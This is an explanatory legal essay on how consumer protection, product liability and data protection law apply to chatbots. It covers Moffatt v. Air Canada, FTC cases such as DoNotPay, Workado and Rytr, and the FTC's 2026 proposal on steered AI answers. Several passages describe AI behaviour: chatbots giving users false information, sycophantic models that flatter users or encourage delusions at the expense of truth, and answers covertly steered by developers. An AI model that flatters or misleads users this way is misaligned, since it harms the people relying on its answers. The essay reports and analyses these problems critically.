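# Consumer protection law as a means of overseeing language models

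## The three bodies of law and what each must prove

Consumer protection law governs how businesses must treat the people who buy or use what they sell. Dickinson (2025), in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, traces it to fifteenth-century English disputes over undelivered wool and spoiled wine. In the past few years, public agencies, injured users and privacy regulators have begun to apply it to chatbots, especially those that run on a language model, a program that generates text after training on a very large body of writing. Most of the laws they use were written before chatbots existed.

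The cases rest mainly on three bodies of law. UDAP laws forbid unfair or deceptive acts or practices in trade. Product liability law requires a maker or seller to pay for injury that a defective product causes. Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known early ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's support chatbot about the airline's reduced bereavement fares. It wrongly answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to another page of the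 site, where the airline stated that it did not accept requests for the reduced fare after a trip.

Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions, applied for the refund within a week and exchanged emails with the airline for about three months. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund. The tribunal ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. Of this, $650.88 was damages, which the tribunal calculated as the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement price, and the rest was interest and fees.

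The claim was negligent misrepresentation, which comes from judges' past decisions rather than a statute. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the website and the company responsible for all of it. The correct page did not help the airline, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a site is accurate and another is not. The airline also relied on its contract terms but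 never filed the relevant ones.

The ruling's significance is limited, because a small-claims ruling binds no other court and Air Canada put up a thin defence, with no evidence about how the chatbot worked. According to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, a spokesperson later said that the airline's chatbot predated generative AI. The case therefore probably did not concern a language model, but its reasoning does not depend on the technology.

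Air Canada was the deployer, the business that puts a system in front of users. Nobody brought the developer, the company that builds the system, into the case. Meghan Bridges, a litigator interviewed by National Magazine, said the "big unanswered question" is whether an AI company owes a duty of care to a consumer with whom it has no contract. Another lawyer, Kirsten Thompson, compared the likely dispute to one between an employer and a staffing agency, each blaming the other for a bad temp. Barry Sookman, also a lawyer, doubted that a claim like Moffatt's would always succeed against a real AI system. If customers know that such systems make mistakes, he said, a court may find it unreasonable to rely on them.

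Moffatt won on a form of negligence. The same facts would have led to quite different results under each of the three bodies of law.

### Unfair or deceptive practices

In the United States, the central provision is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces it. Deception and unfairness are separate violations, each with its own test.

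The FTC (1983) set out the test for deception in a policy statement that still applies. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do about the product. The agency does not have to show that anyone was actually misled.

Several details of the statement matter for chatbots:

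- Where a company aims a practice at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would take it.
- The agency presumes that express claims are material, and treats claims about health or safety the same way.
- It leaves alone obvious puffery that ordinary buyers do not take seriously, though it once rejected that defence from a seller who called a television antenna an "electronic miracle".
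- Fine print and routine disclaimers may not cure a misleading message. A company can break the law at first contact even if the buyer learns the truth before paying.

On this test Air Canada's link to the correct page would have been a weak defence. The chatbot made an express statement about price, and a reasonable customer could believe it. (An agency would hardly bring a case over one refund, but it might over a chatbot that gave the same answer to thousands of people.)

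A practice can be unfair without a false statement. It must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC explained how it reads each part of this test in a 1980 letter to two senators. Substantial injury usually means financial harm, but it also includes unwarranted risks to health and safety, as when a company distributed free sample razor blades in a way that let them reach small children. A small harm to a large number of people can also qualify. Emotional harm ordinarily does not, although the letter says it may in an extreme case with a tangible injury. This limit is a problem for complaints that a chatbot fostered dependence or distress.

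The balancing step includes the burdens of a remedy, such as weaker incentives to innovate, so a developer can argue that a safeguard would make a useful product worse for everyone. On avoidability, the FTC normally expects buyers to shop around, but it steps in when a seller obstructs free choice or exploits highly susceptible people. A notice may not be enough to make harm from a chatbot avoidable. According to Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, users can form a close emotional bond with a system even when they know it is a machine, and there is some evidence that labels deepen their trust.

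The FTC's remedies are weaker than its broad mandate suggests. According to the FTC (2025), it can bring a case before its own administrative judge and order a company to stop, or ask a federal court for an injunction. Many companies settle by accepting an order without admitting liability. Civil penalties generally come only later, if a company violates an existing order or knowingly breaks a specific FTC rule. The agency used to win refunds in the same court action as the injunction, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in AMG Capital Management v. FTC that the statute did not allow this. *Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter Joined by Chair Lina M. Khan* (Slaughter, 2022) describes that path as foreclosed. The remaining route is slower because the FTC must first complete its own proceeding and then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest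 or fraudulent. Private individuals cannot sue under Section 5.

Every state has a consumer protection statute modelled on or similar to the FTC Act. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) explains that the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can usually seek injunctions, civil penalties and restitution. Consumers can usually bring their own suits too, and can often recover their lawyers' fees or multiplied damages. *Consumer Protection in the States* (Carter, 2018), a survey for the National Consumer Law Center, found that maximum civil penalties ranged from $1,000 to $50,000. Where a court counts each affected customer as a separate violation, even the low figure could add up quickly for a chatbot with millions of users. At the time of the survey, three states required the attorney general to prove in any enforcement action that a business acted knowingly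 or intentionally, and South Dakota's ban on deception also required proof of knowledge and intent. Another 2018 finding was that 21 states barred consumers from suing over an intangible injury such as an invasion of privacy.

New York long prohibited only deceptive practices, but a new law also lets the attorney general, and no one else, act against "unfair" and "abusive" ones, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New York Expands Consumer Protection Law Giving the AG Broader Powers* (2026). The law took effect on 17 February 2026 (HSF Kramer, 2026). Under California's Unfair Competition Law, people who lost money can obtain an injunction but not damages, according to Justia's *Consumer Protection Laws*.

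The European Union's counterpart is the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005). Under Article 5, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer. The Directive also treats misleading and aggressive practices as unfair. European courts define the average consumer as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", which Dickinson observes is close to the American reasonable consumer. Here too, the standard allows for vulnerability. If a trader could foresee that a practice would affect only people who are vulnerable through age, infirmity or credulity, the test uses the average member of that group instead.

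National authorities enforce the Directive, and they can stop a practice without proving actual loss, intent or negligence. Since 2022 it has also entitled consumers to remedies, including compensation, a price reduction and ending the contract. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The proposal keeps the Directive's substance and adds digital obligations, which EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) counts at nearly twenty. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it, and the Directive remains in force for now.

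### Product liability

Moffatt lost only money and so would have had no product liability claim in most American states, where courts limit such claims to physical injury and damage to other property. Product liability matters more in cases where someone died or was physically harmed after long use of a chatbot.

Injured people usually plead two theories together. The first is negligence, which concerns the company's conduct. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Atkinson and Morrison, 2024) lists the four elements of negligence: a duty to act as a reasonably prudent person would, a breach of that duty, a causal link, and an actual injury. One of its examples is a claim over whether a company took reasonable precautions to prevent its model from giving out information that someone then used to do harm.

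Under strict liability, the second theory, the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The maker is liable even if it took every reasonable care. American courts developed the doctrine in the 1960s, largely because a buyer had little hope of finding out what had gone wrong inside a factory. It is at least as hard for a buyer to find out what went wrong inside a language model.

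Every user of a given version of a piece of software gets much the same thing, so the argument is usually about a design defect rather than a fault in a single copy, like a crack in one bottle. American courts have two tests for a design defect.

Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or foreseeable way. The test suits familiar products such as cars, which people expect not to catch fire when parked. It is harder to say what an ordinary person expects from a chatbot in the third month of daily conversation, and defendants can argue that no settled expectation exists.

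Under the *risk-utility test*, a court or jury weighs the danger of the design against its usefulness, and considers whether a safer design was feasible and at what cost. Many states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. Suppose a chatbot went on talking as usual with a user who described plans for suicide. The claimant might propose a version that ends the conversation and shows a crisis line. The company could reply that this version would also cut off novelists, nurses and people who only wanted to talk. Both sides would then need evidence on how often each kind of error happens, and the company holds most of it. California makes the claimant's case easier by requiring the maker to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury.

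*Failure to warn* is a separate ground for liability. A company is liable if it did not tell users of a risk that it knew or should have known about, and if a proper warning would have prevented the injury. Because liability depends on what the company knew or should have known, this ground is close to negligence even when a claimant pleads it as strict liability, and the company's internal test results can become the main evidence. Many courts will not accept a warning in place of a safer design if the maker could reasonably have removed the danger.

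Product liability law applies only if a chatbot counts as a product, rather than a service or a form of speech. American courts have only begun to decide that question, starting with Garcia v. Character Technologies. The European Union settled it for software by law when it revised its product liability rules.

### Data protection

The chatbot gave Moffatt false information about a fare rule. If it had instead made a false claim about Moffatt, such as inventing an unpaid debt, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) could have applied, provided the company was subject to it. The GDPR covers personal data, which is any information relating to an identifiable person, and almost anything a company does with that data, from collection to deletion. It binds whoever decides why and how the data is processed, which for a chatbot may be the developer, the deployer or both.

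Four of the GDPR's requirements recur in the chatbot cases. First, the company needs a *lawful basis* for each use of personal data. The GDPR lists six, including consent, the performance of a contract, and the company's legitimate interests. Developers that collect text from the open web cannot realistically ask everyone who appears in it for consent, so they tend to rely on legitimate interests. That basis holds only if the processing is necessary for a genuine interest and the rights of the people concerned do not override that interest.

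*Transparency* means that a company must tell people what it does with their data and why, generally even when it got the data from another source. *Accuracy* means that it must keep personal data correct and take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors. This duty is hard to apply to a model that hallucinates, or presents false statements as fact, because there may be no record to correct, only a tendency to produce the wrong words. For *children*, where an online service relies on consent, a parent must give or authorise it if the child is under 16 (member states may lower the age to 13), and the company must make reasonable efforts to check that a parent did so.

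Unlike the other two bodies of law, the GDPR also puts the burden of proof on the company, which must show that it complies. A regulator can therefore act on missing paperwork before anyone is harmed. Each member state has a data protection authority, which can order a company to correct or erase data, suspend or ban the processing, and impose fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A ban can amount to shutting a chatbot down in that country. People can complain to the authority or go to court for compensation, including for non-material damage such as distress, but to get compensation they must prove some damage beyond the violation itself.

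| Law | Who may bring a case | What harm is needed | Does intent matter? | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | The FTC | Deception: a material point on which consumers are likely to be wrong. Unfairness: actual or likely substantial injury | Not for an order to stop; knowledge matters for most penalties and refunds | Order to stop, injunction; later penalties and refunds |
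| State UDAP laws | Attorneys general and, with limits, consumers | Often none for the state; usually a loss for consumers | In most states, no | Injunction, civil penalties, restitution, damages |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | National authorities and consumers | Likely distortion of consumers' decisions; actual harm for individual remedies | No | Order to stop, fines, compensation, end of contract |
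| US product liability | The injured person or the family | Physical injury or damage to other property | No under strict liability; negligence requires carelessness | Damages, sometimes punitive |
| GDPR | Data protection authorities and the people concerned | None for the authority; some damage for compensation | Not for an order; a fine requires intent or negligence | Order to correct, erase or stop processing; fines; compensation |

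### Where a chatbot's answer comes from

To win under any of these laws, a claimant or agency has to tie the harm to something a company did. With an older chatbot this is simple. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's note on Moffatt, points out that Air Canada's chatbot may have been a rule-based system, which matches keywords in a question to answers written in advance. If so, the false refund rule was a sentence that an employee wrote or forgot to update. Nobody writes a language model's individual sentences, which result from several earlier decisions. Claimants and agencies have challenged different decisions in different cases.

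*Training* comes first. The developer gathers an enormous quantity of text and has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of a passage, adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers each time to slightly improve the prediction. The resulting system can continue almost any text plausibly, but it holds no list of verified facts, which is one source of hallucination. Data protection authorities have concentrated on training because the text is full of personal data.

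In *tuning*, the developer turns this general predictor into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers, and then on ratings, from people or other models, of which answers are better. The model shifts toward whatever earns high ratings. If raters like agreement and praise, the model can become sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or safety. A claimant who alleges that a chatbot encouraged a delusion is usually challenging choices the developer made during tuning, and will call them a design defect.

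*System instructions* are text that the developer or deployer places before the user's first message, generally out of the user's sight. They may give the chatbot a name and personality, restrict it to certain subjects, or supply a company's refund policy. If an airline's chatbot misstates a fare rule, the cause might be an outdated policy document in these instructions, or the document might be correct and the model's answer inconsistent with it.

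Finally, *filters* are separate checks on the model's inputs and outputs. They can block a request, replace a draft answer with a crisis line, or route a user who appears to be a child to a stricter version. A suit over a missing or weak filter has an advantage under the risk-utility test because the claimant can often specify the same product with the filter switched on as the alternative design.

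A language model usually generates its replies with some randomness, so the same question can get a correct answer one day and a false one the next. A screenshot like Moffatt's proves what answer the chatbot gave on that occasion. To prove how often the chatbot gives false answers, or that the company knew it did, a claimant needs the developer's test results and logs. A deployer in Air Canada's position may not have those either. It typically controls the system instructions and some of the filters, while another company did the training and most of the tuning.

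## The FTC's cases over what AI sellers promise

The FTC can avoid much of this difficulty over proof when a company has advertised how well its AI works. The agency has long held that a seller who makes a factual claim about a product's performance also implies that it has evidence for the claim. If the seller lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim, the claim is deceptive. The FTC can therefore ask for the company's tests instead of having to establish how often a chatbot is wrong, and a company that ran no tests has little defense.

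The FTC applied this rule to AI sellers in Operation AI Comply, five cases it announced in September 2024. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books", according to the FTC. Three of the cases were against schemes that promised people a large income from buying online shops supposedly run with the help of AI. The FTC alleged that one of them, Ascend Ecom, had defrauded its customers of at least $25 million. The other two cases were against DoNotPay, which sold legal help, and Rytr, which sold a writing tool. The five commissioners voted unanimously in every case except the one against Rytr.

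### Claims without tests

DoNotPay offered subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It told customers they could sue for assault without a lawyer and generate valid legal documents in no time. It also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of breaches of federal and state law, using only the customer's email address.

The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired any lawyers to check the results. The company had built the service partly on OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the agency alleged that nobody had trained any part of it on a comprehensive and current body of law. Gizmodo's *DoNotPay Has to Pay Up Over World's First Robot Lawyer* reports that, according to the complaint, a glowing quotation on the company's website that appeared to be from the Los Angeles Times came from a platform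 where high school students post their own writing.

DoNotPay settled, and the final order of January 2025 requires it to pay $193,000 and to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of the legal features. DoNotPay can keep selling the chatbot, but it may not claim without evidence that its service can replace a professional. In response to public comments on the settlement, the FTC said this restriction covers any profession, not only law.

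The case against Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, centered on its claim that the detector it sold could tell with 98.3 percent accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. Workado also said that the detector had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built nor trained the underlying model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They wanted to detect machine-written academic text, so they had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

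Workado ran no tests of its own. It took the 98.3 percent figure from the students' published results on academic text, although its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain writing. The students had also published results for non-academic text. On a mixture of human and AI writing, the model's best accuracy was 74.5 percent, and it caught only 53.2 percent of the AI-written texts.

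The two figures measure different things. A detector can miss nearly half of all AI-written texts and still sort three-quarters of an evenly mixed batch correctly, if it rarely labels human writing as AI-written. The FTC blurred this difference when it announced the case, giving the detector's accuracy on general-purpose text as 53 percent. Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection, later attributed the figure to "internal testing" in a footnote to his *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026), although Workado had done none. This mistake does not clear Workado, since 74.5 percent is also far below the accuracy it advertised.

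The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 requires no payment from Workado, but the company must have "competent and reliable evidence" whenever it makes a claim about a detector. This means tests or other research that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. Workado must also keep the test data, any results that contradict its advertising, a record of how it kept training material out of the test, and its reasons for thinking that the test resembles customers' actual use. The order lasts 20 years and requires the company to email its subscribers about the settlement.

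Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing. The second group also wanted Workado to publish the detector's accuracy on its website. The FTC declined both requests, saying that a ban on unsupported claims was enough. The main limit of the evidence rule is that the company still chooses who does the testing, and it needs no evidence if it makes no claim about accuracy.

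In the Air AI case the FTC alleged far larger losses and recovered less than it had from DoNotPay. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), Air AI, five related companies and their three owners took about $19 million from entrepreneurs and small businesses. They sold business coaching with software tools for $15,000 to $30,000. They also charged $25,000 to $100,000 for licences to use and resell a "conversational AI" that would supposedly make phone calls of up to 40 minutes, remember everything and do a sales agent's whole job without training or management.

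The FTC alleged that the software often could not place a call, book an appointment or record an email address. Customers had to write out an answer to every likely question in advance. One licence holder spent months preparing a test agent for a building company. The agent read out parts of the script that were not meant to be spoken, hung up on people moments after they answered, and invented replies to questions the licence holder had not covered.

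The FTC's case against Air AI was mostly about money. The company's sellers told buyers that they would earn back their investment within months, and guaranteed a refund if they did not. The agency alleged that the company rarely paid these refunds. In August 2024 one of the owners wrote to customers that the company was "completely out of cash", and according to the FTC it went on selling licences afterwards. The FTC relied on Section 5 and on its rules on telemarketing and the sale of business opportunities. When a company breaks one of these rules, the agency can ask a court directly for refunds, which it can no longer do for ordinary Section 5 claims because of a 2021 Supreme Court ruling.

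A right to refunds is worth little if the defendant has no money. The settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC agreed to suspend nearly all of it because the defendants could not pay. They owe $50,000, half the price of the most expensive licence. The suspension depends on their sworn financial disclosures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission filed stipulated order for injunction against Air AI Technologies*. The conduct terms are stricter, permanently banning the owners from selling business opportunities and from making earnings claims about anything without evidence. The FTC asked the federal court in Arizona to enter the order in its *Unopposed Motion to Enter Into Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2026), filed on 24 March. The order has legal force once a judge signs it.

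DoNotPay, Workado and Air AI all settled, so no court decided whether the FTC's allegations were true.

### Rytr and the means of deception

Those three cases concerned what a seller told its customers. In Rytr, the FTC objected to what customers could do with the product.

Rytr's writing assistant had 43 templates for text such as emails, blog posts and story plots. From April 2021 these included "Testimonial & Review", which produced a finished review after the user chose a tone and typed a few keywords. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Rytr, one user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the tool wrote a review describing a dog that smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. The FTC argued that such a review would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted it, because the user had supplied none of these details.

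Rytr let subscribers generate unlimited reviews for $29 a month. Its records showed that 24 of these subscribers had generated more than 10,000 each. One produced over 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches, and another over 83,000 for specific packing and moving services.

The FTC charged Rytr with unfairness and deception. It called the review template an unfair practice because the template had little or no legitimate use and was likely to flood the market with fake reviews that readers could not recognise. Consumer Reports (2024), a consumer group, supported the case, arguing that fake reviews persist because those who post them, and the platforms that tolerate or assist them, face too few consequences. Rytr had not itself misled anyone, so for the deception charge the agency relied on a doctrine called *means and instrumentalities*, which makes it unlawful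 to supply others with the means to deceive the public.

The doctrine goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case, FTC v. Winsted Hosiery. A clothing manufacturer had sold garments falsely labelled as wool to shops that knew the labels were false, and argued that it had therefore deceived nobody. The Court held it responsible because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers. The FTC later used the same reasoning against makers of punchboards for illegal lotteries, and against organisers of pyramid schemes who wrote the false sales pitches that others repeated. In Waltham Watch (1963), an appeals court applied it to a clockmaker that had licensed its famous name to a seller it knew was misleading buyers.

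The FTC usually also alleges that someone went on to deceive consumers. It made no such allegation in Rytr, an omission that Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* describes as unusual. Rytr still settled. The commissioners made the order final by a 3–2 vote in December 2024. It banned Rytr from offering any service dedicated to or advertised for generating reviews, but Rytr could keep the rest of its writing tool.

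Both Republican commissioners dissented when the FTC brought the case. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) argued that the template had an obvious lawful use, because an honest customer could correct the draft. He wrote that the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the product to break the law. Otherwise, he argued, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be liable too. He compared the case to the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in favour of Sony, whose video recorders could copy television programmes illegally but also had substantial lawful uses. He added that it was too early to regulate AI so aggressively, and that banning a tool that helps people write raised free speech problems. He conceded that he might have supported the case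 if the template had no legitimate use, but he saw no facts to support that.

Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, focused on unfairness. She considered the injury speculative because the FTC had not identified a single draft that anyone had posted. She also argued that the FTC had ignored the benefits. A draft about dog shampoo, for example, might remind an owner that the dog's shedding had got worse, which would lead to a more useful review. Her wider complaint was that companies that settle never test the agency's theory in court, yet other companies read the settlements and change what they do.

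The lack of any published review was a serious gap in the FTC's case, but the dissents do not adequately explain how many drafts some users generated. No single user could have 83,000 honest opinions of moving companies, and Holyoak herself accepted in a footnote that some of these drafts seemed likely to be fake if used. The comparison with pencils is also loose, since a pencil does not invent a customer's experience. On Ferguson's own test, the FTC might have had a narrower case if it had alleged that Rytr had reason to know from its records what its heaviest users were doing.

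A year later the FTC adopted the dissenters' view. President Trump had signed an executive order in January 2025 on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and the White House's AI Action Plan followed in July. The plan told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025 the FTC cancelled the Rytr order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025), only two of the agency's five seats were filled, by Ferguson, now the chair, and Mark Meador, also a Republican. This was the first time the FTC had acted on the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

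The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* closely follows the dissents. In it, the two commissioners reasoned that Rytr had not written deceptive marketing material for others to use, and that its product was not inherently deceptive because the original complaint itself described a legitimate use. The agency had also never alleged that Rytr knew, or should have known, that particular customers were breaking the law. The unfairness charge failed because the complaint lacked facts showing a likely injury. Since there had been no violation, the commissioners concluded, the earlier order protected nobody and any burden it placed on innovation was undue. They gave no evidence that it had held back Rytr or any other developer.

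Rytr agreed to the cancellation, so nobody argued for keeping the order. No court reviewed the order or its reversal, and neither settles the law. State attorneys general can still try the same theory under their own statutes. For now, a company that offers a general-purpose model need not expect an FTC case merely because someone could use the model to deceive. The risk is greater if the company knows about the misuse. Many AI companies keep logs and look for abuse, and on the FTC's current reading those records could establish the knowledge that was missing in Rytr.

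### Enforcement since the reversal

The change of leadership has mattered much less for false advertising. Ferguson voted for the case against DoNotPay on the same day he voted against the Rytr case, and the FTC brought the Workado and Air AI cases while he was chair. Commissioners disagree over how far the agency may go beyond a seller's own claims. The result on that question has depended on who sat on the commission, since the facts about Rytr did not change between 2024 and 2025.

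Mufarrige, a former chief of staff to Holyoak, told advertising lawyers in March 2026 that promoting American AI was a top priority for the agency. Mufarrige presented the Workado and Air AI cases as part of a "pro-growth" approach, reasoning that people will not widely adopt a new technology if sellers lie about it. But Mufarrige described the Rytr order as a grave threat to the development of American AI. The FTC has so far opted to study companion chatbots used by children, ordering seven companies to hand over information.

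Lawyers who advise companies read the policy similarly. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concluded that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, called the policy a "dual approach" of less enforcement aimed at the technology and continued enforcement against false claims.

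The cases that DiResta reviewed in August 2026 fit that description. FBA Machine, one of the online-shop schemes from Operation AI Comply, agreed to a $15.7 million judgment, which the FTC partly suspended, and its owner accepted a permanent ban on selling business opportunities. Another case concerned "Active Listening", an advertising service sold by CMG Media and two smaller firms. They told advertisers that AI could pick out customers from conversations near their phones and other smart devices, and that those customers had consented. The FTC alleged that the service did not listen to anyone, and that the firms resold email lists from data brokers at a large markup. CMG Media agreed to pay $880,000 and the others $25,000 each, without admitting the allegations, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*.

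None of the companies in these cases develops a leading language model. DoNotPay and Workado put their own brands on models that others had built and made their own promises about them. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that would apply deception law more directly to developers, by covering those that steer a model's answers without telling users.

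## When a chatbot's false or steered answers count as deception

The July 2026 proposal would extend the FTC's oversight beyond sellers' advertising to chatbots' answers. Italy's competition authority took a simpler approach in 2025, when it investigated the Chinese developer DeepSeek for failing to warn people clearly that its chatbot could make things up.

### The FTC's theory of steering

The proposal is the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Both sitting commissioners voted to publish it on 1 July, and the public had until 31 July to comment. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal with no effective date.

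Some websites wrongly say the FTC issued the statement in March. AI Law Wiki's *News FTC AI Policy Statement 2026*, for example, gives 11 March 2026. The mistake probably comes from Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025 and which gave the FTC 90 days to publish a statement. The agency missed the resulting 11 March deadline by more than three months.

Even a final version would only announce how the FTC intends to enforce Section 5, and would not bind companies or courts. The agency's earlier statements on deception and unfairness summarised existing case law, but TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, pointed out in March that none of the FTC's consumer protection cases about AI appears to have produced a decision on the merits.

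The FTC argues that AI companies have made consumers an implied promise that their systems "aim to produce the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". It infers this promise from the marketing of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". Users therefore expect answers that serve their requests, and the FTC says that more than 90 percent of the time they accept those answers without checking them. In the FTC's view, a company that steers the model towards some other goal without telling users takes advantage of that trust, whatever its motive. The agency's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions to correct what the developer sees as historical injustices.

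The FTC accepts that models balance accuracy against brevity, clarity and other goals, and that users will often expect this, so it does not treat every hidden trade-off as deceptive. In a footnote it exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce material that the First Amendment does not protect. A company can also avoid deception through disclosure. According to the summary reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the company must make clear that it is prioritising objectives other than those consumers asked for or would expect.

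Hallucinations fall outside the theory because nobody intends them. In a passage quoted by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), the FTC says they do not "in and of themselves" raise issues under Section 5, since they come from the limits of the technology rather than from a decision to work against users' expectations. But a company that advertises a particular accuracy rate still needs evidence for it, as Workado did, and one that hides a known problem might deceive by omission.

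On behalf of 21 attorneys general, including the District of Columbia's, Massachusetts warned that the FTC's distinction may not last, because developers may become able to prevent many hallucinations and would then be choosing whether to do so. To some extent, developers already make this choice when they decide how carefully to filter training text and whether tuning rewards unsupported guesses.

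Sycophancy is harder to classify. A developer that tunes a model on users' ratings may not want it to mislead people by flattering them. But if the developer's own tests show that it does, and the developer keeps the tuning because users like the result, it has arguably deliberately put users' approval ahead of accuracy. The FTC could then treat the flattery as undisclosed steering, although the examples that commenters quote from the proposal are mostly about politics.

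### The attempt to override state AI laws

The executive order also told the FTC to explain when the FTC Act preempts, or overrides, state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the order singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The original act banned "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI output that might lead to decisions disfavouring people. Colorado repealed and re-enacted the law in amended form on 14 May 2026, but the FTC still used it as the main example in the proposal it published about seven weeks later.

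The FTC reasons that a company afraid of liability under such a law might make its model less accurate in pursuit of "equity" and hide the change from users. That would be deceptive, and complying with the state law would be no defence. This is ordinary deception law, but the agency also argues that a state law requiring a firm to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5, which preempts it to the extent of the conflict.

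However, the FTC has not pointed to a state law that requires a misleading claim or omission, as Sayyed (2026) objects in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*. Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, notes that a company could change its model as the state requires and tell users about the change. By the FTC's own account, adequate disclosure prevents the deception, so the company can obey both state and federal law.

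The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that applies economics to legal policy, is sympathetic to a single national framework but reaches the same conclusion. ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with Section 5. It also criticises the FTC's reliance on its main precedent, Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline, which concerned natural gas. Congress had regulated natural gas so thoroughly that it left no room for the state law, whereas state consumer protection statutes have operated alongside the FTC Act for decades.

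The attorneys general add that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law displaces state law. They also dispute the premise that preventing discrimination makes a model less accurate. An employer's screening tool that automatically rejects older applicants, for instance, does not become less accurate when its developer corrects it.

A court would probably give the FTC's view on preemption little weight. As Sayyed explains, courts discount such views when an agency announces them outside formal rulemaking, and a binding rule on deceptive practices would require a much longer procedure with hearings and a factual record. Courts would probably still accept the narrower point that a state law does not excuse a misleading claim.

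### Which promise the company broke

ICLE's main objection to the steering theory is that the FTC has not identified a broken promise. ICLE examined the published terms and policies of six AI providers and found that all six warn about errors. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%". Anthropic tells users not to rely on an answer without confirming it independently. xAI's terms for its chatbot Grok include a similar warning, although xAI advertises Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". ICLE considers that slogan puffery, and doubts that a reasonable consumer who has been plainly told about errors would expect perfect accuracy or neutrality.

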